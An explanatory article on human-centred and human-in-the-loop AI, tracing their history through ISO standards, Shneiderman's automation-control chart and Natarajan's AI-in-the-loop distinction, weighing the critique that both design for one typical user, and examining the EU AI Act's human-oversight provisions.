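# Human-centred and human-in-the-loop AI, and the critique that they design for one kind of user

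## What human-centred and human-in-the-loop AI are, and how they arose

Human-centred AI means designing and judging AI systems by how well they serve human needs, abilities and control. For example, a hospital might ask its nurses what they need from a warning system before anyone builds it. In human-in-the-loop AI, a person supplies labels, feedback, corrections or approval at a set point in a system's training or operation, as when a bank's software flags odd payments and waits for a clerk to confirm them. Human-centred AI grew out of ergonomics and the study of how people use computers, while human-in-the-loop AI comes mostly from machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples. People mention the two together because both are meant to keep a person in charge, or at least to take people into account.

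Critics of human-centred and human-in-the-loop AI say that both tend to design for a single typical user, with a typical level of skill, job and background. They call this one-size-fits-all design, which gives every user the same interface, explanation and division of work, whatever their expertise, role or situation. Whether the criticism is fair depends a good deal on what the two programmes are, and their own members do not fully agree about that.

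### From human-centred design to human-centred AI

The psychologist Wei Xu, in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), dates the idea behind human-centred AI to the Second World War. In Xu's account, engineers before the war relied mainly on training operators to get performance from a machine, and afterwards they began to design the machine to suit the operator. The engineer Mike Cooley later brought the phrase "human-centred systems" into arguments about skilled work in *Architect or Bee?*, when computer-aided design was replacing the drawing board.

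In the 1980s, developers of personal computers took what Xu (2021) calls a "technology-centered approach" and again ignored the needs of ordinary users. As the computers spread, users' difficulties became hard to overlook, and a new field, human-computer interaction, formed to address them. Its professional group within the Association for Computing Machinery dates from 1982.

By 1999 the approach was settled enough for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to publish a standard, *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems*. It sets out four activities for project managers to repeat until a system meets its requirements: studying the context of use (the users, tasks, equipment, and physical and social surroundings), specifying what users and their organisation require, producing a design, and testing it against those requirements. Under one of the standard's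 principles, designers must decide which functions to give to people and which to the technology. ISO warned them against automating everything the technology can do and leaving people the rest.

ISO has since replaced that document with ISO 9241-210, whose current edition is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). According to its introduction, the principles have not changed substantially since the first version, and ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025. Human-centred AI therefore inherits a standard that is essentially from the era of shrink-wrapped software and automated banking, and someone still had to work out what changes when the software learns.

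Xu (2019), in *Toward Human-Centered AI*, proposed one of the first frameworks for human-centred AI, which had three parts. Ethically aligned design avoids discrimination and does not replace people. Technology development aims at machine intelligence closer in depth to human intelligence. Human factors design makes the system explainable, comprehensible, useful and usable, and Xu thought the research agenda of the time was neglecting this part. Xu argued that AI researchers were repeating the history of the personal computer, when experts designed products for other experts in their field. Explainable AI, the effort to make a system show the reasons for its output, was producing explanations that data scientists could follow but most other people could not. Human-centred AI therefore began partly as a complaint that AI was being designed for one kind of user, the engineer.

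Stanford, Berkeley and MIT set up institutes for human-centred AI at the same time. Stanford's began with a conversation in 2016 between two neighbours, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, then the university's provost. Li was worried that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that few were women or from underrepresented groups. The institute formally launched on 18 March 2019, though Stanford had introduced the initiative the year before, and some histories give 2018. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li and Etchemendy set out three principles: study AI's human impact and guide development in light of it, augment human capabilities instead of replacing people, and develop AI as subtle as human intelligence. Google's blog essay *How to make AI that’s good for people* similarly proposes automating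 the repetitive, error-prone and dangerous parts of a job, leaving people the creative and emotional parts, and letting concern for the effect on humans guide each step.

Companies wanted guidance that product teams could readily apply. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) offered 18 design guidelines, published by Microsoft, which they described as "generally applicable". The guidelines cover first use of a system, ordinary use, what happens when it is wrong, and how it changes over time.

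### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who was writing about user interfaces in the early 1980s, developed the best-known framework in the field. It criticises a scale of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Each step up the scale gives the person less control. The six levels that car makers use to describe self-driving work the same way.

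Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this logic is mistaken because automation and human control are separate quantities. A designer can plot them on two axes and aim for a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, automatically sets the aperture and focus, compensates for a shaking hand and adjusts to difficult light. The user still previews the picture, frames it by moving and zooming, turns the flash on or off, decides when to shoot, and can crop or brighten the result afterwards. The 1978 scale cannot represent this combination of high automation and high control.

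Some designs in the other corners of the chart also work well. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano involve high human control and little automation, because people value the activity itself. Clocks and mousetraps score low on both. The dangers are at the extremes of automation and human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that one automatic flight system could not fail, left it out of the user manual, and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Interlocks guard against excessive human control. For example, a jet engine's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

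A device for pain relief after surgery can sit in any of the four corners, depending on its design. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump chooses the dose from the time of day and the patient's bodily signs, but its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a fourth design, which keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to set safe doses for that patient and disease. It also explains the limits to the patient and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

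Shneiderman argues from well-chosen examples but tested nothing, and concedes that researchers still need objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy. Without them, nobody can check whether a given product scores high on both. The camera example also has a problem that matters more for the critics' charge, which is that control depends on what the user knows. The camera sometimes focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, and Shneiderman's answer is that "knowledgeable users" can touch the screen to move the focus. A user who doesn't know this has less control over the same camera. The chart gives each design one position regardless of who uses it, even though the same product can belong in the best corner for an expert and somewhere worse for a beginner.

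In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman described the programme's purpose as amplifying human agency rather than eroding it. Researchers in the field disagree about whether computers should be seen as teammates. Shneiderman insists that they are not teammates and that designers who think of them that way will build worse tools. Xu wrote in 2019 that humans and machines now are teammates, but Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, settles for "tool + collaborator", on the condition that people keep leadership and final authority. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, by Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, nevertheless lists both Shneiderman and Xu among its 26 authors.

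The field has no agreed definition of human-centred AI. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, give both Xu's three-part account and a much looser one from Mark Riedl, which requires only that designers treat an algorithm as part of a larger system that includes people. They also cite a review that sorted the research into four clusters: explainable AI, approaches to design and evaluation, humans teaming with AI, and ethics. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, gathered 81 definitions and found no consensus. Pyae drew 78 attributes from them, reduced these to 26 with the help of 15 experts, and asked 120 AI professionals and domain experts to rate each from one to seven. "Human values" had the highest average rating, 5.91. "Human control", one of the two axes of Shneiderman's chart, was in the second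 tier with an average of 5.38, and opinions on it varied widely. The tier that Pyae labels personalisation ranked last, with averages below 5.19.

That last figure is limited evidence, because the top and bottom scores are close on a seven-point scale and Pyae recruited respondents through email, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and similar channels. Still, if human-centred AI were mainly about differences between users, its practitioners would probably not have ranked personalisation last.

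### The person who trains and the person who approves

Research on people guiding software goes back nearly as far as AI itself. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) begin their history with John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959, a proposed program that a person could improve by telling it things. They list seven later lines of work, many of which researchers have presented as human-in-the-loop.

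The term "human-in-the-loop" has several meanings. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of oversight mechanisms that can apply at any stage of a system's life, from data collection to everyday use. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), researchers use the term broadly but often mean a person whose input helps the AI improve. Outside machine learning, many readers will instead picture an official who approves or overrides what the system produces.

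Active learning is the classic form of human-in-the-loop training. The software starts with a small set of labelled examples, then searches a large unlabelled set for the cases where its predictions are least certain. A person labels those cases, and the software retrains on the larger labelled set and repeats the process. A radiologist might label a few hundred informative scans instead of many thousands of routine ones.

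In interactive machine learning, the person and the system share control more evenly. The person watches the model's output, decides what to correct, and can supply demonstrations, rankings or evaluations as well as labels. This person may be a data scientist, an expert in the subject or an ordinary user.

Most people who have trained an AI model have done so by rating its answers. On the ChatGPT web page, users of OpenAI's chatbot could rate an answer up or down, mark a regenerated answer as better, worse or the same, and add comments. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI combined answers that users had flagged as non-factual with other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which score answers by how well people are likely to judge them. OpenAI then used those scores to make its next model, GPT-4, invent fewer facts.

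*AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) describes a tool that gives the human the job of approving the AI's work. It helps researchers extract data from large numbers of published studies. The software extracts each item, gives a source and a reason for its choice, and jumps to the relevant passage. The researcher then checks every data point. Early use suggests that this saves time over a person working alone, but the evidence so far is anecdotal feedback and pilot work.

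The two jobs also differ in whom they affect, which bears on the critique that these approaches design for one kind of user. An approver, such as a researcher who rejects a wrong figure, changes one entry in one dataset. A trainer, such as somebody who marks a chatbot's answer as bad, helps, along with everybody else who rates answers, to shape the answers that other people get later. Those people's skills, jobs and tastes may differ greatly from the trainer's.

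### Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop

Natarajan and colleagues use two examples to argue that many of the systems called "human-in-the-loop" are mislabelled.

In their first example, an AI system recommends videos, and a person can correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The system then decides what to show based on that correction and whatever else it has learned. In their other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury. Steroids can raise blood sugar, so the AI suggests that the physician reconsider. The physician may reply that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it matters more. Or the patient may never have mentioned the diabetes, in which case the physician changes the prescription.

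The video recommender and the physician's software both take input from a person, compute, and make suggestions, but they differ in who decides. The recommender chooses the video, and the human correction is one more input. The physician writes the prescription, and would be treating patients even if the software didn't exist. Natarajan and colleagues reserve the term human-in-the-loop for the recommender's arrangement and call the physician's AI-in-the-loop, because the AI assists a person who makes the decision.

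They complain that human-in-the-loop research typically treats people either as labelling oracles, who supply the right answer on request, or as sources of domain knowledge, whose rules and advice the software takes in as constraints. They object that this assumes people like working as efficient labelling machines. The term "oracle" also suggests someone interchangeable, with no job, habits or particular level of skill that a designer needs to know about. The research does not always treat people this way, since Natarajan and colleagues point out that a system facing malicious or mistaken advice has to model how credible each human expert is. But credibility concerns how far the software should trust the person, not what the person might need from the software.

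In the steroid example, the same alert is redundant for a physician who has already weighed the diabetes against the pain, but new information for one whose patient never mentioned the diabetes. An evaluation that measures only the alert's accuracy would score both cases the same. Natarajan and colleagues want evaluations of AI-in-the-loop systems to also cover how the person and software work together and whether health outcomes improve, with measures specific to particular users or populations. They warn that both arrangements can inherit bias from data and from the knowledge built into the model, but that when the person decides, that person can also misread the AI's output.

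They sort tasks from six sectors into those that suit automation with a human in the loop and those that call for collaboration. Four of the six sectors are below.

| Sector | Automate, with a human in the loop | Collaborate, with AI in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting early Alzheimer's disease from scans and other patient data | Choosing and adjusting a treatment plan |
| Education | Grading assignments, with the teacher setting the scheme and reviewing uncertain cases | Updating lessons in light of how students are progressing |
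| Finance | Flagging suspicious transactions for people to confirm | Advising on an investment strategy |
| Cars | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |

The columns overlap because tasks of one kind can contain tasks of the other. Checking whether two drugs interact is well defined and suits automation. General medical diagnosis includes many such checks, but is not itself well defined or suited to automation. The same problem can therefore be human-in-the-loop at the level of a single check and AI-in-the-loop at the level of the whole diagnosis.

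The distinction is a good one, but some cases don't fit it neatly. If the test is who decides, fraud detection sits oddly in the left-hand column, since people confirm what the software flags. The paper on the data-extraction tool draws the same line by share of the work. It calls the tool human-in-the-loop because the AI does most of the work, although the researcher checks every entry and makes the final decision on each, which would make it AI-in-the-loop by the test of authority. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* uses "machine-in-the-loop" for the arrangement in which AI recommends and a person decides. The most reliable test is whose answer stands when the person and the software reach different ones. If the person's does, the AI is in the loop, however much of the work it did. Natarajan and colleagues use examples to persuade other researchers to evaluate these systems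 differently. They ran no experiment to show that designers who pay attention to the difference build better systems.

### Where the two programmes meet and where they part

The programmes often describe the same arrangement in different words. In Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People-Friendly AI* (2019), Etchemendy described a bank whose analysts used to check a tiny random sample of each day's transactions for signs of money laundering. The bank then built an AI that scanned every transaction and passed the analysts only the suspicious ones. Etchemendy considers this human-centred AI at its best because it removes drudgery and makes the analysts' work more rewarding. Natarajan and colleagues' table lists almost the same set-up under "automate".

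Some writers treat one programme as part of the other. In the 2026 chapter, Xu places the human in the loop at the lowest level of a hierarchy, where one person works with one system. Above it are organisations, ecosystems of systems and whole societies, each with its own "loop". According to Wang and colleagues, developers of large language models who call their work human-centred have mostly come to mean that they collect feedback from individual users, which is human-in-the-loop training.

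Human-centred AI is a standard for judging a system by what it does for people, while human-in-the-loop describes where a person sits in a process. Either can occur without the other. Lifts no longer have operators, and their machinery decides how the cars move, but Shneiderman offers them as a model of good design because passengers can tell what the lift is doing and get where they want to go. OpenAI relied partly on outsourced workers in Kenya to label examples of toxic language for a tool that detects harmful content. Those workers were in the loop, but the product was meant to serve other people, and including the workers in the process did not by itself ensure that it suited them.

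### What "one-size-fits-all" can mean

The critics' phrase runs together several complaints, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

Designing for one kind of user sometimes means that everybody sees the same interface and gets the same explanation. Xu objected to this in 2019, criticising explanations that only data scientists could follow. Shneiderman's camera is a mild example of the same problem, because how to correct the focus is obvious to some users but hidden from others. A designer can respond by changing what appears on the screen without changing the underlying decision.

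A designer can also set one division of work between person and machine for all users. Under ISO's principle on allocating functions, designers weigh the capabilities of humans against those of technology, which encourages a single answer for humans in general. Natarajan and colleagues assign automation or collaboration task by task, so choosing a treatment plan is collaborative for any physician, regardless of experience. Xu called for research on shifting tasks and decision-making power between person and machine over time, which is different from varying the division by user. Changing the division of work is a bigger step than rewording an explanation, because it changes who is responsible for the result.

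The broadest criticism concerns the cultural and social background of the person designers had in mind. Li's favourite example is scissors, which people have used for thousands of years and which suit right-handed people. Li's more worrying examples are medicines tested on men but prescribed to women, and face recognition that failed on people with dark skin. Wang and colleagues add that the usual methods treat the user as an individual separate from any group or institution, and often assume that what one user says or does holds for that user's wider group.

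Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. A hospital could give nurses and surgeons separate explanations, let senior staff override the software and require trainees to ask first, and the software could still rely on dosing data from trials that enrolled only men.

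## The argument that these programmes assume a uniform user, and the replies

Spelled out, the charge of one-size-fits-all design has four steps:

1. People who work on human-centred and human-in-the-loop AI design for "the human" or "the user", and give everybody the same interface, explanation and division of work.
2. The people who end up using the system differ in expertise, role, culture and situation.
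3. These differences change what helps. A warning that saves a trainee from a mistake may only interrupt a specialist.
4. The two programmes therefore serve badly anyone who differs much from the person the designers had in mind.

Critics usually go on to recommend context-sensitive design, which varies the AI's support with the user, the task or the setting. The four steps alone do not justify this recommendation. A designer could accept all of them and still keep a single design, because several versions cost more to build and test, or because the software would often misidentify the kind of user.

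Nobody disputes that users differ. Experiments can test whether the differences change what helps, and researchers have run some, particularly on doctors. The claim about how people in the two programmes design can be checked against their own writing. It needs the most qualification of the four claims.

Hardly any designer believes that all users are alike, so "assume" has to mean something weaker than "believe". Shneiderman's chart of automation against human control, for example, has no place to record who the user is, so a designer who relies on it can overlook differences between users without ever forming a view about them. That would be a fault in the programme's ideas. But a team may also study its users closely, write down how they differ, and then ship one screen to all of them, and better ideas would not have helped that team because it already knew how its users differed.

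### Whom the critics mean by "the human"

Critics of human-centred AI make at least six separate complaints, and only two of them are about uniformity.

Human factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, make the more direct objection, which is that Shneiderman's chart leaves out the user's characteristics, the limits of human attention, and the setting. Earlier automation researchers mostly studied professionals in tightly regulated work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, and assumed they were qualified, knowledgeable and keen to avoid an accident. Combining a lot of automation with a lot of control is a reasonable goal for people like that. But manufacturers now put similar automation into family cars. In one survey, 83% of drivers could not predict how adaptive cruise control would behave in a particular situation, and 40% said that some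 feature of their car had done something they didn't expect. Most had not looked for further information.

More control can make a user worse off. Older antivirus programs, for example, asked the user what to do about every virus they found. A security expert could answer sensibly, but somebody who knew little about malware could easily choose wrong. Newer programs block or quarantine the file without asking. The older program scores higher for human control on Shneiderman's chart, but it is less safe for an inexpert user. Similarly, somebody who can't walk without help may want a robot to fetch a bottle of water from the next room, but can't supervise it while it looks.

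Experts have limited attention too, so designers have to consider situations as well as types of people. The pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, did not notice that the autothrottle was not controlling the plane's speed. The same pilot might have noticed during a less busy approach.

This is almost exactly the four-step argument, but its proposed solution is weaker than its account of the problem. The human factors critics want systems to let users adjust the level of automation continually, as the task changes and as they see how well the system is doing. That should suit drivers who take an interest in the car, but the survey the critics cite suggests that many drivers don't, and a driver who can't predict what the cruise control will do will struggle to choose a setting for it. The critics also say they want to add to Shneiderman's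 framework, not replace it.

The other charge of uniformity is against the literature as a whole. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025), a philosophical reading of prominent texts in the field, identifies five traits in their picture of the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Universalism matters most here, because a text about the human in general tends to leave out the differences between people. The paper proposes a correction drawn from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human existence as essentially political. In *The Human Condition* she tied politics to plurality, the fact that people are all human and yet no two are the same.

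Anyone who accepts this critique should not expect tailoring (varying the support by group, individual or situation) to fix the problem. Suppose an assistant adjusts its explanations to each worker in an office. It no longer treats the workers as one universal human, but it treats each of them more than ever as a separate individual with private needs. Nobody has asked what they want as a group, or whether they want the assistant. On Arendt's view, it would be better to start with a staff meeting to discuss those questions than with a menu of individual settings.

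A third complaint is about who gets consulted. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, identifies two groups of people at the centre of human-centred AI. The first is the people who build it, a research community that has long lacked broad representation. The second is the people who use an AI system or feel its effects, including those who are assessed by a system they never use. The paper mentions software that claims to infer emotions, which some employers use in hiring and which can lead them to reject an applicant.

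Mihalcea and colleagues give HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, as an example of bad design. When it launched in 2013, many people found the navigation confusing, the insurance terms unexplained and the amount of information overwhelming. Mihalcea and colleagues think that user studies with a diverse pool of applicants could have caught these faults before launch. They are probably right, but the result would have been one clearer website for everybody. A team can consult many kinds of people without designing differently for them, and it can also build several versions of a product without consulting anyone.

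*Which Humans?* is only partly an argument about uniformity. A team that consults people like itself will tend to design for people like itself, and Mihalcea and colleagues warn against letting a small group of developers set the priorities. But they regard human-centred AI as the remedy, and their description of it already includes "adaptability to different human contexts". They add that equal representation can sometimes harm the group that gains it. They give no example in that passage, but a possible one is a community that the police already watch closely, which may not benefit when face recognition gets better at recognising its members.

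Other critics are concerned with people whose data a system analyses but who do not use it. *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury, 2019) examines 55 papers on predicting people's mental health from their social media posts. It finds that the papers describe the people who wrote the posts in five ways: as patients with a disorder, social media users, subjects of science, data for machine learning, and persons. The same paper can therefore treat one individual as both a person and data. Chancellor and colleagues warn that this may unintentionally dehumanise people, and they offer guidelines for stronger research. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2022), Chancellor proposed practices for the field.

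People whose posts end up in a dataset get no interface at all, so the worry about reducing them to data is separate from the complaint about one-size-fits-all design. It does create a difficulty for people who want software to adapt to its users, because adaptive software has to collect data about users to work out what each one needs. A nurse who was only a user of the hospital's software then becomes a subject of study as well, and the same worry applies to the nurse.

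The remaining two complaints are about the idea of human-centredness. One draws on Michel Foucault, who argued in *The Order of Things* that "the human", as something that people study and define, is a recent invention and might not last. Writers on human-centred AI often hope that people and machines will combine into something more capable than either. The critics reply that if this happens, nobody will know what the "human" at the centre refers to. They add that people have often used definitions of the human to exclude others, and that those who can't or won't merge with machines could be excluded too. They also reject the claim that AI has lacked a human centre, because people build it from human knowledge and use it mostly to analyse human activity. And they doubt that more human control will reduce harmful bias.

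That last doubt is relevant to human-in-the-loop systems because the person in the loop also has biases. The rest would still apply even if every user had a perfectly tailored system.

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, counts as AI any relationship in which a device, even an abacus, appears to take over some of a person's mental work. The relationship can enhance the person's thinking, replace it harmlessly, or displace it, which makes the person less skilled. The people whose labour makes the device work, such as the low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's output, are often out of sight. Guest objects that talk of human-centred AI distracts from them.

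Guest gives as clear an example of differing effects as any of the critics, though the argument is not about uniform users. An adult who knows arithmetic loses nothing by using a calculator and gets the answer sooner, but a child who has not yet learned to add can use it to get the same answer and avoid learning how. Guest uses the example to show that harm depends on the relationship between person and device, so nobody can judge it from the device alone. The usual solution is for schools to keep calculators away from children until they have basic numeracy, which means that the adjustment to the user happens in the classroom and manufacturers don't have to change anything.

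### What the programmes' own texts say

The first principle of ISO 9241-210, the standard from which human-centred AI takes much of its method, is that designers must base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments. When describing the context of use, the team should identify the relevant characteristics of the users, or of each group of users, which can include knowledge, skill, experience, training and physical capabilities. A team that designed for one imaginary typical user would be breaking the standard.

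But the standard does not require a team to build more than one version. A team can interview nurses, surgeons and trainees, record how they differ, and then settle on one screen that all of them can tolerate. That may even be the right decision, since a common screen has advantages when the groups share a machine and hand patients over to one another.

Shneiderman had written about differences among users twenty years before he published the chart. *Universal Usability*, his 2000 article about making online services work for nearly every household, names three challenges: the variety of equipment people own, the gap between what users know and what they need to know, and the diversity of the users themselves. Under diversity, the article covers skill, knowledge, age, disability, literacy, culture and income, among other things. Critics of human-centred AI now raise a very similar list.

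None of those things appears on the later chart. The human factors researchers are right about the chart, but its author's earlier work does not assume a typical user. Some of that earlier thinking was lost when the ideas were carried over to AI. A short framework reaches more people than the article behind it, so a product team may know the chart without having seen the list.

Microsoft's 18 guidelines recognise that users differ, even though they are described as "generally applicable" and form one list for every kind of product. One guideline is to match the social norms that users would expect in their own social and cultural context, and another is to personalise the system by learning from what the user does over time. The guidelines don't specify how much a system should vary, or what a team should do when personalising it makes it harder to predict.

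People sometimes cite Xu's hierarchy of loops, which Xu and Gao set out in a 2025 framework, as an answer to the critics. The hierarchy includes organisations and society, so it answers the complaint that the field looks only at individuals. But it does little about the assumption of a uniform user, because adding levels above the user doesn't add variety among users. A hospital could redesign its whole workflow around an AI system, consult its regulator and its patients, and still assume that every nurse works in the same way.

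Human-in-the-loop research is harder to defend because it has no founding standard like ISO's and, in its classic form, treats the person as a labelling oracle. An algorithm that has to choose the next photograph for somebody to label needs a simple model of the labeller, and the simplification does little harm there. It causes problems when an engineer uses the same model for a doctor or a social worker, whose training and workload affect the answer.

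In human-centred AI, the fault lies mostly in the practice rather than the doctrine. Its parent standard requires attention to differences between users, its best-known author argued for that at length in 2000, and Mihalcea and colleagues include it in their description of the field. The exception is Shneiderman's chart, where the framework itself omits these differences. In human-in-the-loop training, the doctrine is more at fault, because its basic method treats labellers as interchangeable.

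The evidence about practice is weaker than either side tends to admit. None of these critics sampled human-centred products and counted how many give everyone the same interface. They read papers and policy statements, or argued from examples. Pyae's survey, in which practitioners rated personalisation lowest, is only a hint about priorities. Commercial pressure plausibly favours uniformity. Mihalcea and colleagues note that the desire to scale may conflict with AI that particular communities shape for themselves. A company can also supply a thousand hospitals more cheaply if it maintains one version rather than ten.

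Defenders can't simply blame practitioners, either. If most teams that claim to follow a standard skip the part about differences between users, the standard is too vague or too easy to satisfy and should be revised. Nobody has yet shown that most teams do skip it.

### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt by legislators to decide how much to specify about the person in the loop. For high-risk systems, it divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These include many systems that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people, as well as AI in some regulated products.

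Most of the provider's side is in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The overseer must be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
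- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- stop it safely

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people a deployer assigns to oversight have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support. The deployer is largely free to decide how to organise its staff to achieve this.

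A third provision, in *Article 9*, is mentioned less often in arguments about oversight but comes closest to what the critics want. Under the European Commission's text, a provider reducing the risks of use must give due consideration to the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect from the deployer, and to the context in which it presumes people will use the system. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

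Together these articles assume that overseers are competent, or that somebody will make them so, but not that they are all alike. The provider predicts what sort of person will oversee the system, and the deployer finds or trains people who fit that prediction. The Act therefore deals with differences between people mainly through selection and training, and requires much less variation in the software. A newly qualified radiologist and one with twenty years' experience need the same five abilities, and only the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows for the different help they may need to acquire them.

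If the people who use the system are less expert or far busier than the provider expected, the Act provides only an indirect way to correct the mistake. Deployers must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, and providers must keep reviewing the risks after the system is on the market. This could reveal an interface that half its users can't work. The Act also requires providers to test their systems against measures fixed in advance, and it permits tests in real-world conditions. Article 9 doesn't require the people in those tests to resemble the eventual overseers. This seems a significant gap, because a system that specialists can oversee in a laboratory may be too hard for a general nurse to oversee on a night shift.

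The wording on automation bias is also rather weak. A provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but a person who is aware of a tendency can still give in to it when tired. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, in whose work a false match can do a great deal of damage.

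The Act recognises differences between users most fully in its rule on training, Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers must support the "AI literacy" of their staff, taking account of each person's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people they will use it on. *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act prescribes no standard course because there is no "one-size-fits-all solution". It suggests training in stages, with the last specific to the person's role.

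Here an official document applies the critics' own phrase to courses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also weakened the rule. Article 4 used to oblige organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they need only take measures to support AI literacy, and the regulation states that they need not guarantee any particular level in anyone. Legislators reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every type of organisation and would weigh most on small firms. This is also an argument against treating everyone the same, but it is made on behalf of companies.

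The duties in Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The new dates come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. The National Law Review notes that the later date applies to medical devices, so a hospital may have no legal duty under the Act until summer 2028 to put a competent person in charge of an AI system inside such a device.

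One reason for the delay is that the detailed technical standards are not ready. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how to apply the oversight articles. Until the standards and guidelines exist, the meaning of "effectively overseen" and "necessary competence" is largely left to lawyers' interpretation.

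The European Union now also allows the Commission to limit the requirements in a range of articles that includes 9 and 14 for AI in some regulated products, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 26 is outside that range, so a deployer might still have to supply a competent overseer even where product law replaces some of the provider's duty to build a system that such a person can oversee.

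### Laws that insert a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think that laws like this tend to go wrong earlier, when policymakers respond to a worrying algorithm by adding a human. The three law professors disagree about AI itself. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes with horrific consequences. They take no joint position on whether a person or a machine should make any given decision, but they agree that regulators often deploy humans "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the larger system to fail.

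Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists in human factors research of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into it by adding a person to do what an algorithm does badly, such as handling an unusual case, and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. But people change when they work with machines. Somebody who watches a system that is right 99 times in 100 finds it hard to stay alert for the hundredth, and so may miss the unusual case they were there to catch. In the terms Crootof and colleagues use, a human-machine system is more than the sum of its parts, and it has problems that neither part has alone.

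A designer who stops at ISO's principle on allocating functions can easily make much the same mistake. The standard at least requires the team to test the result with users, which statutes that require human review usually don't do. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions.

Their complaint is that lawmakers seldom decide what the overseer is for, not that the law treats all overseers as the same. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and helping others deal with the system.

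The roles need different people. Somebody who corrects a diagnosis has to know medicine, and needs time to look at the scan before seeing the machine's answer. Somebody who explains a refused benefit to the applicant needs patience and a good grasp of the rules, but doesn't need to understand the algorithm in any depth. Somebody who is there to take the blame should have the power to change the outcome, or the arrangement is unfair. This makes Article 26 difficult to apply, because it requires the "necessary" competence, and what is necessary depends on which role the person has.

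Crootof and colleagues used the AI Act as an "anti-example", but they were writing about the 2021 draft. The adopted text does say that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose is still broad enough to cover several of the nine roles. Few people are trained both to catch a wrong dose, which protects health, and to give a rejected asylum seeker a proper hearing, which protects fundamental rights.

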